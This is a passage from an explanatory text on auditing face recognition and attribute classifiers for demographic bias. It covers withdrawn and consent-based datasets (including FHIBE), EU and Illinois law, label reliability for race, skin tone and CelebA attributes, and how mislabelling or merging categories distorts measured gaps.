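Several well-known collections were withdrawn in 2019 after Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace documented how the images were gathered and who was using them. Besides MS-Celeb-1M, they included VGGFace2, a large face recognition dataset; DukeMTMC, video recorded on the campus of Duke University; and Brainwash, taken from a livestreaming camera in a San Francisco café. The makers of Tiny Images, the collection behind CIFAR-10, later withdrew it too. Xiang and colleagues also list IJB-A as discontinued. It was one of the two benchmarks that Buolamwini and Gebru had examined and rejected.

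Dataset creators rarely explain clearly why they withdrew a dataset. Microsoft told reporters that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for violating the university ethics board's rules, but not through the dataset's official channels. Peng and colleagues think this vagueness is one reason people kept using the data, since nobody had plainly told them to stop.

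Withdrawal also does little to remove the data. In 2021, the original MS-Celeb-1M was still available from two public archives, five derived datasets contained its images, and 20 GitHub repositories offered models trained on it. Peng and colleagues sampled one-fifth of the papers that cite these collections or their derivatives. Among those published in 2020, the year after the withdrawals, they counted 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC.

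Withdrawn data is used even in work intended to replace it. Xiang and colleagues tested three face verification models, two trained on a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M and one on VGGFace2. This is hard to avoid because auditors have to examine the models that people use.

Results are hard to reproduce when a dataset has been withdrawn but copies still circulate. Researchers who respect the withdrawal cannot repeat earlier experiments, and those who find a copy cannot be sure it contains the same data. Five of the MS-Celeb-1M derivatives are "cleaned" versions with wrongly labelled pictures removed, often a large share of the total. Peng and colleagues ask whether the cleaning removed more pictures from some demographic groups than from others. If it did, two studies that both name MS-Celeb-1M could report different gaps between groups simply because they used different versions.

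Withdrawing a dataset can also obstruct criticism. Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, whom Peng and colleagues quote, argue that researchers need to be able to study datasets that have shaped systems in everyday use. A restricted archive would meet that need better than a public download or complete deletion, but it would have to be set up before copies of the dataset spread.

### FHIBE's consent, terms and costs

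Sony AI released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in 2025 to show that a public fairness dataset could be built on consent. It has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people. Sony hired data vendors, who recruited adults to submit pictures of themselves, sometimes with a second person who also had to sign. Participants learned from the invitation that Sony would publish the images with demographic details, and that strangers might misuse them, for example in deepfakes. Because all the documents were in English, participants first had to pass a short English test. Sony also barred the vendors from paying people to recruit others, so that nobody would feel pressured to join. An image-generating program painted over bystanders, and people then checked every picture.

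*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes how participants can withdraw from the dataset at any time and keep their payment. When someone asks to withdraw, Sony confirms their identity, handles the request within 30 days and publishes a new version without their pictures. It then emails all registered users, who must delete the old version. Where possible, Sony replaces each withdrawn picture with the closest match in pronouns, age group and ancestry. It cannot undo papers or software that others have already produced with the data.

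FHIBE's terms allow commercial as well as academic use, but only for evaluating fairness and reducing bias. Users may train models on it only to develop methods for detecting or mitigating bias, and they may not try to identify the people in the images or predict their gender or race. The project's leader explains in AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025) that Sony did not want the demographic labels used to train race and gender classifiers.

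Hutiri and Hoag add that FHIBE may not be used to evaluate systems for "biometric categorisation", emotion recognition or law enforcement. Read literally, this excludes gender classifiers, the subject of most of the face experiments described so far. Yet Xiang and colleagues themselves used FHIBE to examine how a general-purpose model assigns gender, so the boundary is unclear. Before using FHIBE to test a gender or age classifier, an auditor should get written confirmation from Sony that this is allowed.

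Collecting pictures with consent was expensive. Sony paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 pictures, or $10.75 each, and released 10,318 of them. Quality checks, legal services and the data platform cost about $450,000 more. The total comes to roughly $74 per released picture, not counting the pay of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project.

Sony rejected 5,855 pictures over faulty consent or copyright forms, which accounted for much of the loss. It removed another 3,848 because it suspected that the sender was not the person shown. Xiang and colleagues then searched the web for pictures of 400 people chosen at random from the 2,017 who remained, and found pictures of 14. Some of the 14 may have posted the pictures themselves, but the result suggests that a few dozen similar cases remain among the people who were not checked, so even a signed form is not proof of consent.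 Xiang and colleagues suspect that fair pay attracted some of the fraud, particularly the higher rates that vendors offered for hard-to-recruit groups such as older people.

### Repeatable scores from a changing dataset

A benchmark is useful partly because it stays the same. If a new model scores higher than an old one on identical pictures, the improvement must come from the model. FHIBE is less stable because people have the right to withdraw their pictures. Users must delete old versions of the dataset, so nobody can later rerun a test on the pictures that an earlier paper used.

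Replacing one of FHIBE's 10,318 pictures changes overall accuracy by at most a hundredth of a percentage point, but the effect can be much larger in small groups. Age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone together divide the dataset into 1,234 combinations, and the median combination has nine pictures. In a group of that size, one replacement can change accuracy by 11 percentage points. The substitute may also be easier or harder to classify, since Sony promises to match pose, lighting and similar features only as far as possible.

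A paper should state which version of a dataset it used, and anyone comparing a new model with an old one should run both on the current version. That is impossible if the old model was an online service that has since changed. Testers who kept its result for each picture, under the picture's identifier but without the picture itself, can still compare the two models on the pictures that both versions of the dataset contain.

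### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin and health, unless an exception applies. Gender and age are personal data but not special categories. A company must therefore meet stricter legal conditions to compare error rates by race than to compare them between women and men.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 let developers and sellers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or education, process special categories of personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that paragraph with a broader Article 4a. The change has been in force since July 27, 2026.

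Article 4a keeps the permission for providers of high-risk systems and extends it to deployers, the organisations that use such systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. For these added groups, the suspected bias must be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. The extension does not require them to test. The European Commission had proposed that the processing need only be "necessary", but Parliament and the member states insisted on "strictly necessary", according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

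Everyone who relies on Article 4a must meet the same conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits on re-use and up-to-date security measures protect the data.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
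- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

These conditions suit a private audit but not a public benchmark, because a company that collects race labels under Article 4a cannot share them with other researchers and cannot repeat its own test once it has deleted them. An academic who is neither a provider nor a deployer needs a different legal basis. The new article also does not make a scraped dataset lawful, since its conditions apply in addition to the rest of the GDPR.

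### The Illinois lawsuits

The best-known cases in the United States concern Diversity in Faces, a dataset that IBM released in January 2019 to help reduce bias. It contained a million Flickr pictures and measurements of the faces in them. Two Chicago residents, Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, sued IBM and several companies that had obtained the dataset, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act. The act requires a company to get a person's written consent before it collects measurements of their face.

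The companies other than IBM had not taken the pictures or dealt with the people in them. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* notes that this is unusual for suits under the Illinois law. Anyone who downloads a face dataset could be in the same position.

In October 2022, a federal judge ruled for Microsoft and Amazon because the Illinois law does not apply to conduct outside the state, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft, Amazon granted summary judgement in biometric data privacy lawsuits*. Google won on similar grounds in March 2024, but CADE's *Google settles biometric privacy lawsuit over facial recognition dataset* reports that part of an amended complaint survived that December and that Google then settled. The case against IBM also ended by agreement. None of these outcomes decided whether a fairness purpose excuses the lack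 of consent. As a precaution, Sony accepted no participants from Illinois, California, Texas or Washington for FHIBE.

### Whether an audit justifies using the images

One argument for using images collected without consent is that developers may otherwise not check for bias at all, which is among the options Xiang and colleagues list. A faulty system harms the people it misclassifies, however the test pictures were obtained, and the EU now describes bias detection as a substantial public interest. Scraped pictures are also a harder test. On many tasks, models did better on FHIBE than on scraped datasets, and Xiang and colleagues found FHIBE less visually varied than three datasets collected without the subjects' consent. An auditor who uses only pictures of people who consented may therefore miss errors that occur in ordinary use.

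Opponents reply that later users of a dataset need not share its original good purpose. According to Fortune, the users of MS-Celeb-1M included SenseTime and Megvii, two Chinese companies that supplied equipment to officials in Xinjiang, where the state tracks and detains Uighurs. A dataset diverse enough for a fairness test is also useful for recognising members of minorities. The people the test should protect then bear the risk, though no one has asked for their consent. In the interview with AIhub, Xiang calls it a "catch-22" that measuring bias has meant relying on improperly sourced data.

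Running a finished model on an existing dataset, on a secure computer, exposes the people pictured to little further risk. Publishing a new copy with race labels exposes them to much more, and no audit requires it. The claim that no other dataset is available has become weaker since 2025, at least for tasks that FHIBE covers and its terms permit, such as face detection. The claim is still strong for comparisons of mitigation methods, which need tens of thousands of training pictures. At FHIBE's cost per released picture, a consented dataset the size of CelebA would cost about $15 million.

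## Choosing the sensitive attribute and checking its labels

FHIBE differs from the older face collections in consent and in who supplied the labels. The people in FHIBE described themselves, while annotators or programs judged the faces in CelebA, UTKFace and FairFace. The kind of label a tester needs depends on the harm they are investigating.

### Matching the attribute to the harm

Some harms come from how lighting and cameras capture people. Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Skin Deep*, mention students with darker skin who had to shine extra light on their faces before exam-monitoring software would detect them. Skin tone is the obvious attribute to test for such harms. A program that greets customers as "sir" or "madam" can offend people by contradicting how they see themselves, so its test needs self-reported gender or pronouns. If the worry is that a program repeats onlookers'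 prejudices, perceived race fits better than self-reported race, because onlookers act on the race they see.

*Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023) makes much the same distinction. Self-reported labels suit questions about how a model treats its users' identities, while perceived labels suit questions about how it performs across different appearances. Computer-generated faces can only have perceived labels, because there is no real person to self-report.

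*Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) distinguishes several meanings of "race": the race people tick on forms, the race they feel they belong to, the race they think others see, the race others do see, and physical markers such as skin colour. FairFace records only the race others see. A study that uses it can conclude that a model does worse on faces that annotators judged to be Black, which is slightly different from concluding that it does worse on Black people. Bell and Sagun (2023) use the term "black-annotated" in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* to mark this distinction.

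The choice of sensitive attribute also matters when comparing mitigation methods, because their ranking on UTKFace can reverse when the attribute changes from age to race.

### Perceived, estimated and self-reported labels

The label an observer gives a face depends partly on who the observer is. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (Khan and Fu, 2021) cites research showing that people's own identity affects how they classify others, that observers agree less about faces that are neither Black nor White, and that signs of education influence their judgments. Taking the majority answer from three annotators removes careless mistakes but not misconceptions that all three share. Bell and Sagun criticize the FairFace paper for giving no information about the annotators' training, reference pictures or cultural background.

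Annotators disagree even about visible attributes. To check FHIBE's labels, Xiang and colleagues had each of their data vendors label the same 70 pictures three times. For attributes such as apparent eye colour, agreement was above 80% within a vendor and about 70% between vendors.

A program that estimates race reproduces the judgements in its training labels and adds errors. Kärkkäinen and Joo trained a network on FairFace's race labels and ran it on the external images from their gender experiment. Its predictions matched the annotators' labels for 92.8% of White faces and 81.5% of Black faces, but for only 37.6% of Southeast Asian and 24.7% of Latino faces. Researchers still use such programs in place of annotators. *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (2024), which compares programs that increase image resolution, uses FairFace's race classifier and reports an accuracy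 of about 71% for it on FairFace.

A human check of the program's guesses, as in UTKFace, should catch obvious errors, but a checker may well accept a plausible answer that is already filled in. If the labelling program and the model under test learned from similar pictures, they may also make the same mistakes, and the test will count those mistakes as correct answers.

Self-reported labels avoid the guesswork, but people sometimes have reasons to misreport. Xiang and colleagues suspect that some contributors to FHIBE falsely claimed to come from countries with higher minimum wages. The pictures the researchers removed as suspicious more often showed older people, people with lighter skin, and people with ancestry in Europe, the Americas or Oceania, so any false labels that remain may be concentrated in those groups. *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian face recognition benchmark built from videos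 of politicians, uses the race or colour that each politician declared to the authorities. It warns that electoral quotas and public funding may have influenced the declarations.

Wrong labels usually make a difference look smaller. Take two equally large groups on which a classifier has accuracies a and b, and suppose that a share e of each group carries the other group's label. Each labelled group is then a mixture of the two real ones:

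measured gap = [(1 − e)a + eb] − [(1 − e)b + ea] = (1 − 2e)(a − b)

If 15% of the labels are wrong, a true gap of 20 points appears as 14, assuming the labelling errors are unrelated to the classifier's errors. If the two are related, mislabelling can produce an apparent gap where none exists. Suppose a classifier is right on 90 of 100 women and 90 of 100 men, and all ten of its errors on men are among the 20 men with long hair. If annotators label those 20 men as women, the classifier appears to be right on all 80 "men" and on 100 of 120 "women", a gap of nearly 17 points.

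Relabelling some images from each group will show how much annotators disagree. If the people in the images can still be contacted, self-reports from a sample of them are better evidence.

### Race categories in four datasets

Two datasets may differ in which faces they label "White". Khan and Fu measured how consistently four datasets apply such racial labels: FairFace, Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW) and Labeled Ancestral Origin Faces in the Wild (LAOFIW). All four have labels for Black, White, Asian and South Asian or Indian faces, once FairFace's two Asian groups are combined.

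They trained a separate ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, on 80% of each dataset to predict the race label, so that each network would learn how its dataset assigns labels. Then they compared the four networks' predictions on the same faces. The table gives the percentage of predictions that matched the label in the dataset. Guessing among four equally common categories would score 25%.

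| Trained on | Tested on BFW | Tested on FairFace | Tested on LAOFIW | Tested on RFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 90.3 | 64.1 | 71.4 | 81.1 |
| FairFace | 77.9 | 85.7 | 78.2 | 87.0 |
| LAOFIW | 83.0 | 64.4 | 80.9 | 82.0 |
| RFW | 89.5 | 74.8 | 78.1 | 93.0 |

The datasets' categories clearly overlap, since every network does far better than guessing on every dataset. But the networks trained on BFW and LAOFIW assign labels that differ from FairFace's on more than a third of its faces. The networks trained on BFW and RFW may score high on pictures from their own datasets partly because both datasets contain many photographs of each person. BFW, for example, has 20,000 pictures of 800 people.

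A network might disagree with another dataset's labels simply because it saw too few faces in training. To check, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three parts, trained a network on each part, and measured how well the three agreed on faces from the other datasets. They used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

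A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On FairFace's pictures, networks trained on thirds of the same dataset had an average kappa of 0.60, compared with 0.55 for the four networks trained on different datasets. The networks trained on thirds also agreed more on average on the other three sets of pictures, even though they had much less training data. The exception was LAOFIW, where networks trained on thirds of the dataset agreed less than the four trained on different datasets.

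Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets follow conflicting rules for assigning race. The experiment shows that small training sets are not the main problem, but it is weaker evidence that the rules conflict. Networks trained on three parts of one dataset could agree because those parts share a source of photographs and a selection of people, rather than because they share rules.

The networks agreed most about faces labelled Black, with an average kappa of 0.78, followed by Asian (0.73), South Asian (0.65) and White (0.62). Among faces labelled White, they were most likely to agree if the person was blond. In BFW and RFW, which have several photographs per person, the networks assigned some people the same race in nearly every picture but repeatedly disagreed about others.

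To find out who these people might be, Khan and Fu collected 27 to 49 faces from each of eight ethnic groups, with two groups from each broad region. The figures are kappa values for the four networks.

| Region | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Gambian, 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
| Europe | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |
| South Asia | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |
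| East and Southeast Asia | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |

They read this as a sign of stereotypes, because the datasets contain a narrow range of people in each category and groups outside that range don't fit clearly into any category. They suggest that Ethiopians fall outside the range because most African Americans have roots in West or Central Africa and many of the pictures may come from the United States. The samples are small, and they mix pictures of athletes and politicians with festival and travel photographs, so some of the differences between groups could come from the type of picture, but the gaps in agreement are large. A dataset with equal numbers of Black, White, Asian and South Asian faces may have almost no Ethiopian or Filipino faces, and a test on it will not show how the model treats them.

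Later studies have mostly looked at human agreement on generated faces. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), people judged the race of faces from eight image generators, choosing among six categories and "other". They reliably picked the race named in the prompt for Asian, Black and White faces, but not for the remaining categories, so the study merged those into "Others". In *SynPAIN* (2025), a set of generated faces with and without expressions of pain, two annotators matched the race label 93.0% and 90.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.92. They agreed completely on gender and age. This agreement is much higher than one would expect on photographs, but that may be a drawback, because a generator asked for a face of a given race probably produces a typical one, the kind that was easy for Khan and Fu's networks.

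### Skin tone and hue

Skin tone seems to avoid these problems because it is a physical property that can be described without a theory of race. Buolamwini and Gebru chose it partly for that reason. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to describe how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which never burns. The scale originally had four types, all for white skin, and the two darkest were added later. Critics say it still has too few steps for darker skin.

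The Monk scale, by the sociologist Ellis Monk, has ten steps, each with a colour sample. Google adopted it in 2022 for testing image software. Schumann and colleagues, a Google team that included Monk, photographed 19 people across the whole scale in good and bad light. They collected 25 ratings for each picture, five each from India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana.

The median rating was within one step of Monk's own for 18 of the 19 people. Within each country, the ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.86 to 0.94. This is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the people rated, so 1 would mean that the annotators never differed. High values are easier to reach when a sample is chosen to run from the lightest to the darkest skin, as this one was, but the correlation was still 0.875 to 0.91 on 86,809 faces from everyday photographs,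 most of them light-skinned.

But raters in different countries used the scale differently. In a smaller test, professional photographers in India placed one person at steps 3 to 5, while those in the United States placed the same person at 5 to 7. Three ratings per image is the usual practice, but Schumann and colleagues recommend ten, two from each of five regions, or five ratings if the lighting is good. They add that annotators from the region where the model will be used may be the best choice. They also tried dermatologists, who tended to judge the skin under the clothes, as they would with a patient.

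Barrett and colleagues reviewed 50 computer vision papers from 2017 to 2022 that labelled skin tone. Only nine described the labelling procedure, analysed the uncertainty and reported how many people had each skin tone. Many papers reduced the scale to "lighter" and "darker", and four labelled skin tones with racial terms such as "Asian-skin".

Barrett and colleagues then asked 165 people in the United States to rate skin tone on either the Fitzpatrick or the Monk scale. The choice of scale had no significant effect on how well the raters agreed. They agreed more when they saw a face than when they saw only a patch of skin. One explanation is that a face gives more context for judging the light. Another is that raters guess the person's race and adjust their rating to match, which would make the label less independent of race than it looks.

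Kärkkäinen and Joo reject skin tone as a substitute for race. It varies widely within each race and with the lighting, and in their measurements it did not separate East Asian from White faces at all. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, accept part of this criticism and propose measuring colour as well as lightness. Their program finds the skin in a picture and describes its colour with three standard numbers: L\* for lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white); a\* for green to red; and b\* for blue to yellow. Skin tone is L\*, and hue is an angle:

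h\* = arctan(b\* / a\*)

Skin counts as light if L\* is above 60 and as yellow if h\* is above 55°. A face with L\* = 62, a\* = 12 and b\* = 18 has an h\* of 56.3°, so it is light and yellow. If a shadow lowers L\* to 58, the same person moves to the dark group. The program measures skin color as it appears in the picture rather than the person's actual skin color. This suits a test of what the model receives, but it makes the groups sensitive to lighting.

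| Share of images | Light, red | Light, yellow | Dark, red | Dark, yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebAMask-HQ | 47.0% | 27.5% | 19.3% | 6.3% |
| FFHQ | 52.8% | 13.4% | 29.1% | 4.7% |

Dark, yellow skin is rare in both of these collections, but a scale from light to dark cannot show this because it doesn't measure hue. To test whether hue affects classifiers, Thong and colleagues used an image generator to alter the skin in 30,000 celebrity portraits. Making the skin redder lowered the accuracy of Microsoft's smile detector on unsmiling faces from 80.8% to 69.8%. Hue had little effect on gender classification, but lightening the skin reduced the share of men that Amazon's program classified correctly from 94.8% to 90.7%. The generator sometimes also changed the background or the direction of the eyes, so the effect of skin colour alone is uncertain. Thong and colleagues reduced this problem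 by comparing the altered pictures with unaltered ones from the same generator.

### What merging categories does to a result

Researchers often merge categories to get larger groups or to make two datasets comparable. The merged group's accuracy is an average of the original categories' accuracies, weighted by their shares of the group's test images, so it can hide differences between them.

In this invented example, a classifier has the same accuracy for each race in both test sets. Only the numbers of images differ.

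| | Accuracy | Test set 1: correct / images | Test set 2: correct / images |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | 450 / 500 | 450 / 500 |
| Black | 75% | 75 / 100 | 225 / 300 |
| Asian | 95% | 190 / 200 | 95 / 100 |
| Indian | 94% | 141 / 150 | 47 / 50 |
| Others | 88% | 44 / 50 | 44 / 50 |
| All except White | | 450 / 500 = 90% | 411 / 500 = 82.2% |

With five labels, both test sets show a 20-point gap between Asian and Black faces. With only two labels, "White" and "not White", the first set shows no gap and the second shows a gap of 7.8 points. The second result is also misleading, because it suggests that the classifier works worse for Asian and Indian people than for White people, when it works better for them.

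Age cut-offs have the same effect. Suppose a smile detector is right on 140 of 200 faces under 15, 380 of 400 aged 15 to 34, 279 of 300 aged 35 to 59, and 70 of 100 aged 60 or over.

| Cut-off | Younger group | Older group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 70.0% | 91.1% | 21.1 points, against the young |
| 35 | 86.7% | 87.3% | 0.6 points |
| 60 | 88.8% | 70.0% | 18.8 points, against the old |

One set of answers supports three different conclusions, which can easily happen in practice. When Kärkkäinen and Joo's CelebA network classified gender in the outside pictures, it was right for 53.0% of children under ten, barely above chance, while its accuracy for the older age groups ranged from 84.0% to 91.1%. Dividing people into "young" and "old" at 30 or 40 would obscure that failure by averaging the children with young adults.

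Merging subgroups can also create a difference between groups that doesn't exist within any subgroup. Suppose a classifier is right for 95% of adults and 70% of children of every race. Its accuracy will be 92.5% on a White group that is 10% children and 85% on a Black group that is 40% children. The 7.5-point gap comes entirely from merging the two ages when the groups have different shares of children.

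Comparing FairFace, which has seven race groups, with UTKFace, which has five, requires merging some groups into categories that both share. But merging also makes labels look more reliable. The FairFace network recognised 76.4% of East Asian and 37.6% of Southeast Asian faces in the outside pictures, but scored 88.3% when Kärkkäinen and Joo counted both groups as "Asian". The safest course is to choose cut-offs and merged groups before seeing any results, and to publish the counts for the original categories beside the merged ones.

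### Why FHIBE records pronouns and ancestry

For FHIBE, Xiang and colleagues asked people for their pronouns instead of their gender. Most people already share their pronouns in public, while gender identity and sex can be sensitive information, especially for members of minorities. Asking also avoids assigning someone the wrong gender. They recorded ancestry instead of race because racial categories differ between countries. For example, someone who is considered Black in the United States may not be in Brazil. The dataset has six pronoun categories and 20 ancestry subregions, grouped into five regions. People could choose more than one subregion and are counted in each one they chose.

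FHIBE's pronoun and ancestry labels don't match those in most older datasets, which record perceived gender and race. A comparison has to treat "she/her" as "female" and African ancestry as "Black", and both substitutions will be wrong for some people. Ancestry labels also don't record how strangers see a person, so a tester concerned with discrimination by appearance needs FHIBE's skin and hair labels as well.

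With both kinds of label, Xiang and colleagues could check whether skin tone can stand in for ancestry. Across their tests, performance differed much more between groups defined by both skin tone and ancestry than between groups defined by only one of them. The face detector RetinaFace, for example, did best on people with she/her pronouns, the lightest skin type and Asian ancestry. It did worst on people with he/him pronouns, the second-lightest skin type and African ancestry. A test comparing lighter and darker skin would have counted both groups as lighter-skinned.

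Part of the larger difference comes from dividing the groups further. A merged group's accuracy lies between those of its parts, so further division can widen the gap between the best and worst groups but never narrow it, as long as every image stays in the comparison. Accuracy also varies more by chance in small groups. When Xiang and colleagues identified the best- and worst-served groups, they included only those with at least ten people and corrected for the number of comparisons, which makes examples like RetinaFace more credible. Shuffling the skin-tone labels at random within each ancestry group would test the general finding more directly, by showing how much of the extra difference remains.

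### Whether to label people from photographs at all

Some researchers object to assigning race and gender from photographs at all. Xiang and colleagues argue that such guesses can entrench stereotypes and, when wrong, cause psychological harm. Bell and Sagun argue that better agreement among annotators would not help, because judging gender from a face treats a social category as if it were visible. FairFace also has only two gender labels, so non-binary people cannot be labeled correctly. Khan and Fu add that a few rich countries produce most datasets and so export their own racial categories to places where these make little sense.

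The usual reply is that nobody can measure a difference between groups without labels for the groups. Bell and Sagun accept this and used FairFace themselves. They trained an age-estimation network on equal numbers of faces from each race category, with the same mix of ages in each, and it still did worst on the faces labelled Black. They could not have found this without the labels. Khan and Fu also cite the argument that racial categories affect people's lives whether or not they are sound, so ignoring them does not protect anyone.

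The reply justifies only some of the current uses of perceived labels. It supports using them to measure how treatment differs by appearance, and to label old collections whose subjects can no longer be asked. It does not justify training new programs to predict race, or presenting an annotator's impression as a person's identity. An auditor who can recruit volunteers can ask them their gender and ancestry, and so has little reason to guess.

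## Choosing the task label

A fairness test depends just as much on the label that the classifier has to predict. Many of the 39 that CelebA offers besides gender are unsuitable. A usable task label meets four conditions:

- People agree on it. If two careful annotators often disagree about whether a nose is pointy, a classifier's answer can't usefully count as right or wrong.
- Its errors do not depend on the group. If annotators overlook more smiles on men than on women, the test will show a difference that the classifier did not cause.
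- Every cell has images. Without pictures of women with goatees, nobody can measure how well a classifier recognises them.
- It means the same thing for every group. If annotators call a man of 50 "young" but not a woman of 50, gender is part of the label's definition, and a classifier has to use gender to score well.

### The audit of CelebA's labels

*Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, by Haiyu Wu and colleagues, reports the most thorough check of the labelling company's work, using three tests.

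For the first test, two people independently labelled 1,000 random CelebA images for all 40 attributes, looking only at the cropped faces. They agreed on at least 95% of the images for only 12 attributes. They agreed on about half the images for high cheekbones, pointy noses and oval faces, which is roughly what random guessing would produce.

The second test checked the company's own labels. CelebA contains many copies of the same picture with different brightness or other edits, and a consistent annotator would label both copies alike. Wu and colleagues found 5,068 such pairs. Every attribute had conflicting labels in at least ten of them. Random labels conflict less often when an attribute is rare, so the audit compares the conflicts with the number that chance would produce:

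inconsistency = conflicting pairs / (2p(1 − p) × all pairs)

where p is the share of images with the attribute. The result is 0 for perfectly consistent labels and 1 for random ones, which makes it one minus the kappa that Khan and Fu used for race labels.

| | Disagreements between two annotators, per 1,000 images | Conflicts in 5,068 duplicate pairs | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| High cheekbones | 512 | 343 | 0.136 |
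| Pointy nose | 490 | 860 | 0.425 |
| Attractive | 377 | 482 | 0.193 |
| Wavy hair | 299 | 441 | 0.194 |
| Young | 169 | 190 | 0.097 |
| Smiling | 141 | 196 | 0.077 |
| Blond hair | 101 | 112 | 0.083 |
| Male | 23 | 12 | 0.005 |
| Mouth slightly open | 17 | 178 | 0.070 |
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 10 | 0.022 |

All three disagreements about eyeglasses concerned people who had pushed their glasses up onto their heads. A written definition would have settled them.

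The blond hair label has fewer disagreements than most, at 101 per 1,000 images. But only about 15% of CelebA's faces are labeled "blond", so there are about two disagreements for every three blond faces.

The third test covered the 12 attributes the annotators had agreed on most. For each one, two people checked at least 500 images that the company had labelled "yes" and at least 500 that it had labelled "no", and settled their disagreements before comparing their answers with the company's.

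| | Wrong among "no" labels | Wrong among "yes" labels |
|---|---|---|
| Goatee | 0.96% | 57.40% |
| Wearing necklace | 5.36% | 55.80% |
| Bald | 0.41% | 43.40% |
| Wearing necktie | 0.97% | 30.00% |
| Grey hair | 3.78% | 17.00% |
| Wearing earrings | 8.07% | 17.00% |
| Moustache | 7.09% | 9.60% |
| Wearing hat | 1.05% | 5.80% |
| Male | 0.18% | 4.20% |
| Eyeglasses | 0.43% | 3.00% |
| Mouth slightly open | 20.86% | 1.60% |
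| No beard | 39.20% | 1.19% |

Most attributes have far more errors among the "yes" labels than the "no" labels, or the reverse. The abstract swaps the two figures for "mouth slightly open", but in the detailed results the errors are consistently among the "no" labels. Some of the errors are debatable. For example, the company may have seen a necklace in the full picture that is missing from the cropped face.

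Even a low error rate in the "male" label could matter a great deal for a small group such as blond men. About 68,000 of CelebA's training images have that label. If 4.2% of them show women, about 2,900 images are mislabeled. If those women are blond as often as the other women in CelebA, about 24% of the time, then nearly 700 of the 1,387 "blond men" in the training set are women. This estimate is rough because it is based on 21 errors in 500 images, and the auditors may have misjudged some faces. Even so, anyone who reports a classifier's accuracy on blond men should look through the pictures first.

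Wu and colleagues then corrected the "mouth slightly open" label throughout CelebA. They checked 60,858 images by hand and relied on agreement among trained networks for most of the rest. The share of open mouths rose from 48.3% to 63.4%. They trained four kinds of network on the original and the corrected labels, with these ranges of accuracy:

| | Tested on original labels | Tested on corrected labels |
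|---|---|---|
| Trained on original labels | 94.0–94.2% | 85.2–86.0% |
| Trained on corrected labels | 85.3–86.1% | 95.2–95.5% |

The networks trained on the original labels had learned the company's mistakes along with the task. Wu and colleagues call correcting the test set alone counter-productive, because accuracy then falls. But that correction is useful for an audit, since 85% is the better estimate of how well those networks recognise an open mouth. The lower left figure shows that a network that recognises open mouths well loses nine or ten points when tested on the original labels. An audit that uses those labels may also underrate a finished model that was never trained on them.

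### How wrong labels create a gap

Suppose a perfect smile detector classifies images of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and half of each group is smiling. The annotators missed 5% of the women's smiles and 20% of the men's, and made no other mistakes.

| | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 500 | 500 | |
| Labelled smiling | 475 | 400 | |
| Measured accuracy | 97.5% | 90.0% | 7.5 points |
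| Measured true positive rate | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Measured false positive rate | 25 / 525 = 4.8% | 100 / 600 = 16.7% | 11.9 points |

The detector found 100 smiles on men that the annotators had missed, and the test counts each one as a false positive. As a result, the equalized odds difference is 11.9 points even though the detector makes no mistakes. A worse classifier that repeated all the annotators' mistakes would score 100% for both groups.

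More generally, let π be the share of a group that really has the attribute, u the share of those people whom annotators label "no", and v the share of the others whom they label "yes". A perfect classifier then gets these scores:

- measured accuracy = 1 − πu − (1 − π)v
- measured true positive rate = π(1 − u) / [π(1 − u) + (1 − π)v]
- measured false positive rate = πu / [πu + (1 − π)(1 − v)]

Because π appears in all three, a false gap can arise even if annotators make mistakes at the same rate in both groups. Suppose 20% of women and 2% of men are blond, and annotators wrongly label 1% of the non-blond people in each group as blond. A perfect classifier would then have a measured true positive rate of 96.2% for women and 67.1% for men. That 29-point gap would look like the effect of skewed training data. When a cell is small, the number of wrong labels must be small relative to it, which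 equal error rates across groups do not guarantee.

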